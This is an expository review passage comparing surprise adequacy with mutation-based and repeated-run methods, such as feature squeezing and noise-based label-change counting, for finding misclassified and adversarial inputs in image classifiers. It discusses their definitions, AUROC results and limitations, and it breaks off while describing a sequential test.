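# Mutation-Based and Multiple-Testing Methods for Finding Corner Cases in Neural Networks, Compared with Surprise Adequacy

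## Corner cases and the ways of looking for them

A corner case is an input that a trained neural network misclassifies, or would misclassify after a small change. A handwritten 4 that a digit reader labels as a 9 is a corner case, and so is a 4 that it labels correctly but would label as a 9 if one stroke were slightly longer. Engineers want to find such inputs before a system goes into use, and can look for them in several ways. Surprise adequacy (SA) measures how far the network's internal response to an input is from its responses to the training data. Mutation methods make slightly altered copies of the network (mutants) and count how many label the input differently from the original. Repeated-run methods put one input through the network several times, slightly altering the input or switching off random parts of the network each time, and compare the outputs. Other methods combine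 several statistical tests on a single input.

### Classifiers, labels and the cost of labelling

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or one of ten numerals for a scanned digit. A neural network classifier applies a series of layers in turn, each a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, write this as $g(x) = f_L(f_{L-1}(\ldots f_1(x)))$ for an input $x$ and $L$ layers. Each number in a layer's output is the activation of one neuron, and the whole list for a chosen layer is the input's activation trace. The last layer returns one number per class, and the class with the highest number is the prediction. These numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so people usually read them as probabilities.

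The layers contain weights, which start out random. Training runs a large collection of examples with known answers (the training set) through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Engineers then try the network on new inputs, the test set. A test label is the right answer for one of those inputs, and usually a person has to supply it. Without the label, nobody can be certain whether the network's prediction is wrong.

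Labelling is the expensive step because several annotators typically cross-check each label, and fields such as medical diagnosis need specialists, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*. In semantic segmentation, the network assigns a class to every pixel of an image, so annotators have to label every pixel by hand. Kim, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, tried SA on this problem with road images from Hyundai Motor Company. They saved 30 to 50% of the manual labelling cost by leaving images with low surprise unlabelled, with negligible effect on the measured accuracy.

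As a network improves, more of this labelling work goes into confirming correct answers. In *Improved Surprise Adequacy Tools for Corner Case Data Description and Detection*, Ouyang, Marco and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. It classified 99.17% of the test images correctly. That leaves 83 errors, so someone labelling the test images in random order would label about 120 for each error found.

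In *AdaStop*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare the cost of a label, $c$, with the value of a discovered error, $v$. The next label is worth buying only while its chance of exposing an error exceeds $c/v$, which is 5% with labels at \$1 and errors at \$20. They ranked the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) by DeepGini, a score that is high when the network spreads its output probabilities over several classes, and revealed the labels from the top. The first 2,348 labels exposed 945 of the network's 1,196 errors, or 79%, whereas the same number in random order would expose about 281. Stopping there gives a net value of \$16,552, compared with \$13,920 for labelling the entire pool. Their default stopping rule doesn't look especially well tuned, since a cruder rule that waits for 50 correct predictions in a row reached \$18,272. Most of the saving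 comes from the ranking, though, and corner case methods are meant to provide a good one.

### What counts as a corner case

Authors use the term "corner case" in different ways. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of AI safety methods, notes the disagreement and defines corner cases as inputs that result in unexpected or incorrect behaviour. Driving researchers often apply the term to situations on the road instead. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, follow a definition that requires "a non-predictable relevant object/class in a relevant location", and their examples range from dead camera pixels to a bear in a residential street. The bear scene would count even if a network recognised the bear. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*,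 object that lists of difficult scenarios do not scale, and they define driving corner cases through the distribution of the training data. *Criteria for Uncertainty-based Corner Cases Detection in Instance Segmentation* (2024) attributes corner cases to the trained model's erroneous behaviour, whether the cause is an outlier, a shift in the data or the model's own architecture.

Ouyang and colleagues also define the term relative to a network. Their corner case set is

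$$\{x \mid DL(x + \text{perturbation}) \neq label(x)\}, \qquad 0 < |\text{perturbation}| \leq \varepsilon$$

where $DL$ is the class that the network outputs, $label(x)$ is the true class and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The formula leaves open whether one harmful perturbation is enough or whether all of them must do harm. One is the natural reading, because the set is supposed to include correctly classified inputs close to a class boundary. Inputs that the network already gets wrong belong to it as well, since a tiny enough change will normally leave the wrong answer in place.

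Which inputs count as corner cases depends heavily on $\varepsilon$, and the definition doesn't set its value. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, show MNIST digits with small, deliberately chosen perturbations that made their network err 100% of the time. If $\varepsilon$ allows changes of that size, practically every digit is a corner case for that network, and the term no longer distinguishes some digits from others.

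The definition also runs together groups of inputs that most of the literature treats separately:

- Misclassified inputs are those where the network's answer differs from the true label. Establishing this takes a label.
- Inputs near the decision boundary lie close to the surface where the network's answer switches from one class to another. The current answer may well be right.
- Adversarial inputs are the work of an attacker. Xu and colleagues define one as a misclassified input that results from changing a correctly classified input, the seed, by a limited amount.
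- Out-of-distribution inputs come from a different source than the training data.

An example from Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, shows that these categories don't always coincide. For a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, a photograph of an airplane is out of distribution. But if the airplane shares the features the network uses to tell dogs from cats, the output may be "dog" with high confidence, so the photograph can lie far from the decision boundary. Nobody has tampered with it, so it isn't adversarial either. Whether it counts as misclassified is partly a matter of convention, because both available labels are wrong and $label(x)$ is not among the network's classes. An out-of-distribution input can also be harmless, as when a network trained on photographs correctly labels a cartoon cat "cat".

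An input near a decision boundary is not necessarily ambiguous. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) call an input truly ambiguous if more than one class has a non-zero probability of being correct. This does not depend on which network is used, whereas a decision boundary does. Of the 300 MNIST test images with the most spread-out output probabilities, only 18 seemed possibly ambiguous to them. Some of the others were not proper digits, and some were clear digits for which the network failed to favour one class.

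Ouyang and colleagues define corner cases broadly but measure detection only on misclassified inputs, because they reason that not every corner case is detectable. Their "corner-case data coverage" is the share of these inputs, 83 in the MNIST test set, whose score exceeds a threshold. A correctly classified 4 that was nearly classified as a 9 is a corner case by their formula, but flagging it does not increase coverage. The coverage results are therefore mainly evidence about how well a method finds errors, not near-errors.

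### Flagging, ranking and judging a test set

A corner case score can serve at least three jobs, and being good at one of them doesn't guarantee much about the others.

At run time, inputs arrive one by one, and the system must decide without a label whether to act on each prediction or fall back on something safer. Weiss and colleagues call a detector used for this decision a supervisor, and give the example of one that disengages a car's autopilot when uncertainty is high. Someone must choose the alarm threshold in advance, and computing time matters because the car is moving.

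Before release, testers usually have a large pool of unlabelled inputs and a limited labelling budget, so they need to rank the inputs. Li, Chen and colleagues define this as a search for the ordering of the pool that maximises some measure of value, which in practice rewards orderings with the errors near the front. Only the order matters, so no threshold is needed, and someone who wants a subset can take the top of the list.

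The choice of selection method also depends on what the labels are for. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, distinguish finding errors from estimating the network's accuracy and from choosing data for retraining. These goals can conflict badly. In the CIFAR-10 run above, 40% of the labelled images were errors, so estimating accuracy directly from those labels would give 60% for a network that is right 88% of the time. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 selection methods and found that those which favour varied inputs estimated accuracy better than those designed to estimate it.

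The remaining task is to judge whether a whole test set is varied enough and which inputs would improve it. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), who introduced SA in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed surprise coverage for this. They divide the range of surprise values, up to a chosen limit, into equal buckets and compute the share of buckets that the test set reaches. Mutation score, the share of mutants that the test set distinguishes from the original network, serves a similar purpose. Selecting inputs for the highest surprise is the wrong strategy here. Kim and colleagues explain the need for an upper limit with the example of a traffic sign photograph, which might score extremely high on a classifier of animal photographs.

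### AUROC

Authors report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) for flagging and often for ranking. The curve plots the share of targets a detector catches against the share of normal inputs it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a random target gets a higher score than a random normal input.

Suppose a detector gives two misclassified images the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three correctly classified images the scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a misclassified image with a correctly classified one. The score of 0.9 is higher than all three scores it is paired with, and 0.4 is higher than 0.3 and 0.1 but lower than 0.7. The misclassified image has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average,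 and a detector that scores every misclassified image above every correctly classified one would have an AUROC of 1.

When errors are rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. For example, a detector that flags 90% of the 83 MNIST errors and 5% of the correctly classified images could easily have an AUROC of around 0.93. It would flag about 75 errors, but also nearly 500 images that the network had classified correctly.

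The AUROC also depends heavily on which group of inputs the detector is supposed to find. Weiss and colleagues tested detectors on MNIST networks whose training data included ambiguous digits, so ambiguous test images were in distribution. DSA, the form of SA based on a ratio of distances, had an AUROC of 0.98 on invalid inputs (pictures of clothing) but 0.48 on ambiguous digits. LSA, the form based on estimated density, had only 0.17 on ambiguous digits, which means that it usually gave them lower surprise than ordinary ones. The entropy of the output probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, did better on ambiguous digits (0.97) than on invalid inputs (0.79). Claims about how well DSA detects corner cases should therefore specify the group of inputs.

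### The claim about "mutation and multiple testing"

The wording of the comparison between SA and other methods comes from one sentence in Ouyang and colleagues' discussion of limitations. They acknowledge that DSA takes extra computing time, but call that time "relatively acceptable" compared with other methods "adopting mutation and multiple testing". They give no timings for DSA or the other methods.

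The published review reports for *Improved Surprise Adequacy Tools* show that the sentence about mutation and multiple testing was added during review. A reviewer asked how much computation the paper's modified versions of DSA add and what the end-to-end running time was. The reply described only how the computation grows. For most versions, the work per input is proportional to the size of the training set, so a full test run on MNIST involves about 600 million distances. The same reviewer separately asked for a subsection on limitations, and the sentence appears in the text added in response. It looks like a reassuring remark at the end of a list of weaknesses, and it's probably a mistake to treat it as a finding.

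The sentence's two citations make it harder to interpret. *Feature Squeezing*, by Xu and colleagues, compares the network's output on an image with its output on simplified copies, for example with fewer colours. The method leaves the network unchanged, and the paper lists how little computation it needs as one of its advantages. In the other paper, Feinman and colleagues run each input 50 times with randomly chosen neurons switched off, and also estimate how densely the training data fill the region around the input's activation trace. Switching neurons off is the closest either paper comes to mutation, but each change lasts for only one run and the trained weights stay the same. The second paper is also an odd one to contrast with surprise adequacy, because Kim and colleagues describe LSA as an extension of the density estimate by Feinman and colleagues. Ouyang and colleagues do discuss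 a method that mutates networks, DeepMutation, in their introduction. They argue there that finding corner cases by small mutations is extremely challenging in networks with millions of parameters, but they don't cite DeepMutation for the claim about time.

The sentence very likely uses "multiple testing" in the looser of its two senses, to mean running one input several times and comparing the results. Both cited papers fit that description.

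In statistics, "multiple testing" means carrying out several hypothesis tests and controlling the false alarms that accumulate across them. Suppose each of ten independent tests wrongly rejects the hypothesis that an input is normal for 5% of normal inputs. If any rejection raises an alarm, the false alarm rate is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the ten tests. Each may then reject only 0.5% of normal inputs, and the combined rate falls to just under 5%. Neither cited paper makes such a correction. Some detectors do, but they are a separate family from the repeated-run methods, and the sentence is not evidence about their speed.

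## Surprise adequacy: distance between activations

Surprise adequacy is based on the assumption that a network is more likely to err on an input that it processes unlike any in its training data. Kim and colleagues therefore compare activation traces rather than the images themselves. Two photographs that look very different can have almost the same trace, and an imperceptible change to a few pixels can change the trace greatly.

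Engineers prepare each network once, after training, by running every training input through it and recording each input's trace and predicted class. Measuring a new input doesn't require its true label. Engineers run it through the network once to get its trace and predicted class, then compare its trace with the training traces. They usually use only the training traces with the same predicted class, because an input can be surprising as a 4 even if it would look ordinary among all ten digits.

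### LSA: how crowded the region is

The likelihood-based form, LSA, estimates how densely the training traces fill the region around the new one. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell-shaped hill on every training trace and averages the heights of all the hills at the new trace:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{x_i \in T_c} K_H\big(\alpha(x)-\alpha(x_i)\big), \qquad \mathrm{LSA}(x) = -\log \hat f(x)$$

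Here $\alpha(x)$ is the trace of input $x$, $T_c$ is the set of training inputs that the network assigns to the predicted class $c$, and $K_H$ is the hill, whose width depends on the bandwidth $H$. The minus sign makes rare traces score high. LSA can be negative because a density can be greater than 1. An LSA score is useful mainly for comparison with the scores of other inputs for the same network and layer.

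Density estimates become unreliable when traces are long. Kim and colleagues use a single layer and drop neurons whose output hardly varies over the training data, because the calculation failed when they used all neurons. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, note that earlier implementations seem to have avoided the problem by using a layer with few neurons. The choice of layer in an LSA experiment may therefore depend partly on what the software could handle.

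### DSA: a ratio of two distances

The distance-based form, DSA, first finds $x_a$, the training input of the same predicted class whose trace is nearest to that of $x$. Starting from $x_a$, it then finds $x_b$, the nearest training input of any other predicted class. The score is

$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{\lVert \alpha(x)-\alpha(x_a)\rVert}{\lVert \alpha(x_a)-\alpha(x_b)\rVert}$$

where the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance.

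For an example with invented numbers, take a layer of two neurons and a network that knows only 4s and 9s. The training images it calls 4 have the traces (5, 5) and (7, 4), and those it calls 9 have (11, 13) and (14, 11). A new image has the trace (8, 9), and the network calls it a 4. The nearest training 4 is (5, 5), at a distance of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. From there the nearest training 9 is (11, 13), at a distance of $\sqrt{6^2+8^2} = 10$. DSA is 5/10, or 0.5. (LSA for the same image, with a bandwidth of 2 in both directions, is about 6.4, compared with 3.4 for a trace midway between the two training 4s.)

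The new trace lies exactly halfway between (5, 5) and (11, 13), so the image is about as close to a class boundary as possible. But an image with the trace (2, 1), on the far side of the 4s and well away from any 9, is also 5 from (5, 5) and also scores 0.5. Kim and colleagues recommend DSA for its sensitivity to class boundaries. The ratio accounts for the local gap between classes but ignores the direction of the new trace from its own class, so a high value may indicate either an input near the boundary or an outlier.

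The formula also varies between papers, so two papers that report results for "DSA" may have computed different scores. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Papadakis and colleagues, 2019) gives a version in which both distances start from the new input. With that version, the first image scores 5/5 = 1 and the second scores 5/15 = 0.33, so it does separate them.

### Three variants and the near twin

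The first of the three variants in *Improved Surprise Adequacy Tools for Corner Case Data Description and Detection* makes this same change and measures both distances from the input. Ouyang and colleagues argue that a corner case score should reflect the input's own position relative to all classes, whereas the original denominator describes the position of its neighbour. A score above 1 then means that the training trace nearest to the input belongs to a class other than the predicted one.

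They argue for the other two variants using a case that DSA handles poorly. Suppose the training data contains an image that is as odd as the corner case and has almost the same trace. The distance to the nearest training trace is then close to zero, and so is the DSA score, however strange both images are. Measuring both distances from the input doesn't help, because the numerator is still close to zero.

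The second variant replaces the nearest traces with class centres. It divides the distance from the input to the average of its own class by the distance to the average of the nearest other class. The third uses local centres, which average only the traces around the nearest neighbour in each class. These are either all the traces within a fixed radius or a fixed number of them, for which Ouyang and colleagues give 20 as an example. They prefer local centres because the average of a whole class can represent its edges poorly, particularly when classes differ in size. Their formulas literally average the images and then take the trace of the average image, but this is probably shorthand for averaging the traces, and the table below treats it that way.

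The table extends the invented example with a twin that has the trace (8, 9.1) and that the network also classifies as a 4. Local centres here use two traces per class.

| Score for the image at (8, 9) | Without the twin | With the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Original DSA | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Variant 1, both distances from the input | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Variant 2, class centres | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Variant 3, local centres | 0.91 | 0.45 |

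One twin shifts the centre of a class of three a lot. In an MNIST class of about 6,000 images, it would barely change the result of variant 2, and in variant 3 with 20 neighbours it would have a weight of one twentieth in the average. Variant 3 would still fail if the twin had a few dozen lookalikes.

LSA has the same weakness, although Ouyang and colleagues don't discuss it. If even one of 6,000 traces is identical to the input's, the density is at least 1/6,000 of its maximum possible value, so LSA is within $\ln 6000 \approx 8.7$ of its minimum. That is a very small difference, since LSA values for MNIST can reach the hundreds or thousands.

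The harm a twin does also depends on the rule for sorting the training traces into classes. If the new image is a 9 that the network classifies as a 4, the network almost certainly classifies its twin as a 4 too. Kim and colleagues sort by prediction, so the twin counts as a 4 and hides the error. Sorting by true label would put a correctly labelled twin among the 9s. Variant 1 would then divide 5 by 0.1 and give a score of 50, which is suitably high for an image very similar to a training image that the network misclassifies. Ouyang and colleagues write only $c_{x_i}$ for the class of a training input, which could mean the predicted or the true label.

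They also don't count how often twins occur. Some indirect evidence suggests that isolated odd training images do little harm on MNIST. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) had a similar worry about inputs close to noise in the training data, so they tried keeping only the least surprising training images for comparison. This worked slightly worse than keeping a random selection. But they were trying to detect altered images, and twins might matter more for naturally occurring errors.

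### Finding misclassified inputs

Ouyang and colleagues tested the four versions on the 83 MNIST test images that their network misclassified, with the correctly classified images as the normal group. They repeated the test on photographs of metal castings, where a network with two convolutional layers (layers that look for local patterns in an image) separates defective parts from sound ones. It classified 97.90% of the 715 test photographs correctly, which leaves 15 errors. The AUROC values for the first and last of the three layers they tried were:

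| Score | MNIST, first layer | MNIST, last layer | Castings, first layer | Castings, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DSA | 0.9422 | 0.9759 | 0.7565 | 0.7990 |
| Variant 1 | 0.9657 | 0.9833 | 0.7520 | 0.8002 |
| Variant 2 | 0.9114 | 0.9875 | 0.7584 | 0.9952 |
| Variant 3 | 0.9814 | 0.9966 | 0.9437 | 0.9908 |

Variant 3 raises the AUROC on MNIST only from 0.9759 to 0.9966, but it ranks far fewer correctly classified digits above the misclassified ones. An average misclassified digit has about 34 of the 9,917 correctly classified ones above it, compared with about 240 with the original DSA. Variant 3 was also better at finding misclassified images among MNIST images altered by four kinds of attack, with AUROCs from 0.9226 to 0.9921, compared with 0.8390 to 0.9593 for the original DSA.

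The casting results are less certain because they rest on only 15 errors. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.80 then has a standard error of about 0.07. The gap between 0.7990 and 0.9908 is probably real for this network, but there is too little data to tell whether variant 2 or variant 3 is better. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that variant 3 does best, although variant 2 has the higher figure in the last layer.

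The leap in the last layer, which is the network's output layer, may also have a simpler explanation. If this layer returns two probabilities, $p$ for the predicted class and $1-p$ for the other, all traces lie on one line, with the two class centres near its ends. The ratio in variant 2 is then roughly $(1-p)/p$, which depends only on the network's confidence. The 6,633 training traces lie close together on the same line, so nearly every test photograph has a training trace very near its own, and the original DSA has little difference to measure. That would explain why DSA scored poorly and variant 2 scored so well, but it would also mean that confidence alone might do just as well. Ouyang and colleagues include no confidence baseline. Better evidence for local centres comes from the two convolutional layers, where variant 3 reached 0.9437 and 0.9587 and the other three versions all stayed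 below 0.79.

### Finding altered inputs

Most other tests of SA instead measure how well surprise distinguishes altered test images from the originals. In the original paper, Kim and colleagues made 10,000 adversarial images with each of five attacks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. They fitted a logistic regression classifier to the surprise scores of 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 original images, and tested it on the rest. With DSA computed from all neurons, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.99 on MNIST, but between 0.72 and 0.93 on CIFAR-10, where the network under test had an accuracy of only 82%.

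Weiss and colleagues repeated the MNIST test in 2021 with a different network design, which they trained 100 times from scratch. They used one of the five attacks, the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error. They also added images corrupted in more realistic ways, such as with altered contrast or extra marks. They scored the raw surprise values, and whether the network misclassified an image made no difference to the results.

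DSA detected altered images better than LSA, with a mean AUROC of 0.971 against 0.924 on adversarial images and 0.835 against 0.779 on corrupted ones. These results confirm the original finding that SA reacts to altered inputs. The lower AUROC on corrupted images may be partly due to the task. A digit with slightly lower contrast counts as altered, but the network may process it normally, and then a low surprise score is correct. Because the task here is to detect altered images, the 0.971 isn't directly comparable with the 0.9759 that Ouyang and colleagues obtained for misclassified digits.

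### Retraining the same network

Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same program produce networks with different activation traces, even if their accuracy is practically equal. SA therefore varies between runs too. Across the 100 networks of Weiss and colleagues, the AUROC of LSA on adversarial images ranged from 0.882 to 0.963. The standard deviation of the AUROC on these images was 0.014 for LSA and 0.008 for DSA. On corrupted images it was lower, at 0.008 for LSA and 0.003 for DSA.

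Weiss and colleagues call SA potentially "highly sensitive" to the randomness of training. That description seems a bit strong for DSA, but a range of 0.08 for LSA is wide enough to reverse a comparison between two methods. Weiss and colleagues recommend computing LSA on several independently trained networks and averaging the results. They also found that the spread depends on the bandwidth, and that standard rules for choosing the bandwidth kept the spread low. Ouyang and colleagues describe only one trained network per dataset. All four versions of DSA used the same network, which makes their comparison less sensitive to the randomness of training, but nobody knows how much the differences between them would change with another training run.

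### Choosing a layer

The choice of layer can matter far more than the training run. The Carlini and Wagner attack searches for a very small change that causes an error. In the original paper's MNIST network, LSA from the first convolutional layer detected this attack with an AUROC of 0.99. LSA from the last hidden layer had an AUROC of 0.38, meaning that the attacked images were usually less surprising there than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, LSA from one of the deeper layers had an AUROC of 0.998 for one version of an iterative attack and 0.52 for another. DSA varied less on MNIST, where every layer tested had an AUROC of at least 0.97 on all five attacks.

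In *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023) tried every layer of four image classifiers. The last hidden layer gave the highest AUROC in only 17 of 57 combinations of network, attack and form of SA, although researchers had often assumed it was the best choice because it contains the most abstract description of the input. Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the last layer was best for every version of DSA on both MNIST and the castings. The two findings are compatible if the best layer depends on what SA is being used to detect. A misclassification is an error in the network's final decision, so it makes sense that late layers show it best, while an attack that adds faint noise to the pixels may be most visible in early layers.

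This makes the best layer hard to choose in practice, because engineers need examples of the corner cases they hope to find, and an unknown kind of corner case might show up in a different layer.

Small changes in the number of neurons used from a layer can matter too. In the 2023 experiments on the Carlini and Wagner attack, LSA from the last hidden layer of the MNIST network had an AUROC of 0.69 with all 128 neurons, 0.34 with 120 and 0.64 with 111. Reversing the ranking with 120 neurons would give 0.66, close to the other two values. Most likely, the logistic regression learned to treat low surprise as suspicious with 128 and 111 neurons, and high surprise as suspicious with 120. If so, someone who had no examples of the attack, and therefore treated high surprise as suspicious, would do worse than chance in all three cases.

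### Other tasks and larger networks

DSA needs classes, so it can't be used for a network that predicts a quantity, such as a steering angle. Kim and colleagues explain that without class boundaries, a long distance to the nearest training trace isn't necessarily surprising, and there is no second distance to compare it with. LSA still works because it can measure density over the entire training set.

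So does MDSA, a third form of SA that came out of the Hyundai labelling study. It summarises the training traces as a cloud with centre $\mu$ and covariance matrix $C$, which describes how far the cloud extends in each direction, and measures how far outside the cloud a new trace lies:

$$\mathrm{MDSA}(x) = \sqrt{(\alpha(x)-\mu)^{\top} C^{-1} (\alpha(x)-\mu)}$$

The 2023 paper's printed formula omits the inverse of $C$, but its analysis of the computation includes the inversion. Like the class centres of Ouyang and colleagues, the cloud hardly changes if the test set contains a near-duplicate of one odd training image. For classifiers, Kim and colleagues fit one cloud per class.

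The 2023 evaluation covers five image classifiers and two systems that predict steering angles. The largest classifier is for ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. All five classifiers were less accurate on images with high surprise. This includes the ImageNet classifier and a CIFAR-100 classifier that was right only about half the time, so the link between surprise and error isn't limited to easy data like MNIST.

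Attack detection held up less well. With the layer and neuron filter that Kim and colleagues use by default for the CIFAR-10 network, the three forms had the following AUROC values:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | LSA | DSA | MDSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Basic iterative method, version A | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Basic iterative method, version B | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.993 |
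| Saliency map attack | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

DSA is clearly better on four of the attacks and clearly worse on the fifth. The three forms also differ in how they rank ordinary inputs by surprise. The rank correlation between LSA and DSA was 0.75 on MNIST but 0.10 on CIFAR-10, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. LSA and MDSA were much closer on CIFAR-10, at 0.85. Kim and colleagues recommend MDSA for general use because it takes the least computation. That would be bad advice for someone who used this layer and worried about the Carlini and Wagner attack, since MDSA performs at chance level on that attack.

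Kim and colleagues also retreat from their earlier claim that SA can guide the choice of extra training data. In the original paper's headline example, an MNIST network reached 27.69% accuracy on attacked images after retraining on examples from the whole range of DSA values, compared with 15.60% when the examples came from the lowest quarter. In the 2023 version of the experiment, the figures were 28.86% and 24.57%. They now caution that SA alone is probably not enough to guide retraining, because an input can be unlike the training data without being the most useful for retraining.

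### Recent work

SA is still in regular use, mostly as a baseline for new methods. *MetaSel* (2025), a method for choosing test inputs for fine-tuned networks (networks trained further for a particular task), has LSA, DSA and MDSA among its baselines. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the same three scores to language models for program code. They studied 17 fine-tuned models that look for security flaws, duplicated functionality or maintenance problems. Scores based on output uncertainty were effective at finding failures early, while scores based on internal representations, including SA, were more robust for estimating a model's accuracy. The results varied a lot between tasks and models. All the tasks were classification, and the researchers point out that existing scores of this kind don't carry over directly to models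 that write code, whose output is a sequence rather than a single label.

Li and colleagues suggest why surprise alone misses some errors. They distinguish atypicality, where an input lies far from the training data of its predicted class, from ambiguity, where another class fits the input almost as well. In a demonstration with two crescent-shaped classes of points, a score for atypicality caught errors far from both crescents but underweighted those on the border between them, and a score for ambiguity did the reverse. LSA and MDSA measure only atypicality. DSA partly accounts for the neighbouring class through its denominator, but evidently not enough, since it did no better than chance at picking out ambiguous digits.

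Their own method computes separate scores for atypicality and ambiguity, then combines them. For each class, it measures the distance from the new trace needed to include a fixed share of that class's training traces, and converts this distance into a density. A low density for the predicted class means the trace is atypical, and a similar or higher density for a competing class means it is ambiguous. A single training trace nearly identical to the new one has little influence on the score, because the distance has to reach many training traces.

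## Running one input several times: squeezed inputs, noise and dropout

Unlike surprise adequacy, repeated-run methods mostly don't use the training data. They check whether the network's output stays roughly the same when the input is changed slightly or some neurons are removed, without changing the trained weights. The idea is that a correct answer should hold under changes that wouldn't affect a person's answer, while a wrong answer often depends on details that such changes destroy.

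Three papers from 2017 and 2018 describe the main versions of this approach. All three aimed to detect adversarial images, and only one also looked at ordinary errors.

### Feature squeezing

Images contain far more detail than a classifier needs. An MNIST pixel has 256 possible shades of grey, but the digits stay readable in pure black and white. Xu and colleagues reasoned that attackers hide their changes in this extra detail, so the researchers remove it with operations they call squeezers.

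One squeezer reduces the colour depth. For a depth of $i$ bits, it multiplies each pixel value (between 0 and 1) by $2^i-1$, rounds to a whole number and divides by $2^i-1$. With one bit, every pixel becomes black or white, so an attack that brightens a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 does not change the squeezed image. Other squeezers smooth the image. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated black or white dots. A non-local filter averages similar patches from a wider area.

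The network classifies the original image and each squeezed version, and the score is the largest difference between the outputs:

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \max_s \lVert g(x) - g(x_s) \rVert_1$$

Here $g(x)$ is the list of output probabilities, $x_s$ is the image after squeezer $s$, and the bars denote the sum of absolute differences. If a network that classifies images as 4 or 9 returns (0.9, 0.1) for an image and (0.2, 0.8) for the squeezed image, the distance is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The maximum is 2. Xu and colleagues take the largest distance because different squeezers undo different attacks. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of a sample of ordinary images exceed it, which requires no examples of attacks.

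They tested the detector on up to eleven attacks per dataset, with 100 images for each attack. The best combinations of squeezers gave these results:

| Dataset | Threshold | Successful attacks detected | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% | 0.957 |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% | 0.942 |

The threshold is much lower on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Squeezing hardly affects the output for an ordinary digit, so even a tiny difference is suspicious. On CIFAR-10, the median filter alone lowers the network's accuracy from 94.84% to 89.29%, so it must change the predicted label of at least 5.5% of ordinary photographs, and the threshold has to be high enough to let most of these through. A photograph whose top probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 after squeezing, with the difference going to the other classes,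 has a distance of only 0.6 and is not flagged.

The detection rates also vary a lot between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 98% of the successful Carlini and Wagner attacks but only 21% of those by the older, much simpler fast gradient sign method. Xu and colleagues suspect that the simpler attack makes larger changes, which mild squeezing doesn't undo. The method therefore depends on the error coming from fine detail in the image. It also found few near-errors, flagging between 20% and 25% of the attacked images that the network still classified correctly.

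### Counting label changes under noise

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*, make many randomly altered copies of an image and count how often the label changes. In spite of the title, the network stays the same and only the images mutate. Their score is

$$\kappa(x) = \frac{\text{number of altered copies with a different label from } x}{\text{number of altered copies}}$$

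These methods assume that wrong answers occupy small regions of the input space. If most of the space around any image gives correct answers, a small random change to a misclassified image will often correct the answer, while a similar change to a correctly classified image will seldom make it wrong.

This score comes close to testing the corner case definition of Ouyang and colleagues directly, since that definition also depends on what happens after a small perturbation. Unlike the definition, $\kappa$ compares each copy with the network's own answer, because the true label is unknown. Near-errors can also have a high $\kappa$, and an experiment that tests only for errors will count them as false alarms.

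Wang and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of each image, using up to 500 images per group. With the weakest noise on MNIST, the label changed for 0.13% of the copies of correctly classified digits and for 3.68% of the copies of misclassified ones. For attacked digits, the share was between 4.86% and 10.41%, depending on the attack. Stronger noise made the groups harder to tell apart. Misclassified digits changed label 28 times as often as correctly classified ones with the weakest noise, but only 2.3 times as often with the strongest.

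To turn the score into a detector, they use a sequential test, which adds one copy at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough. After $n$ copies with $c$ label changes, it computes

$$\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{c}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-c}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are change rates a little above and a little below the threshold. A value of 19 or more raises an alarm, and a value of 1/19 or less lets the image pass.

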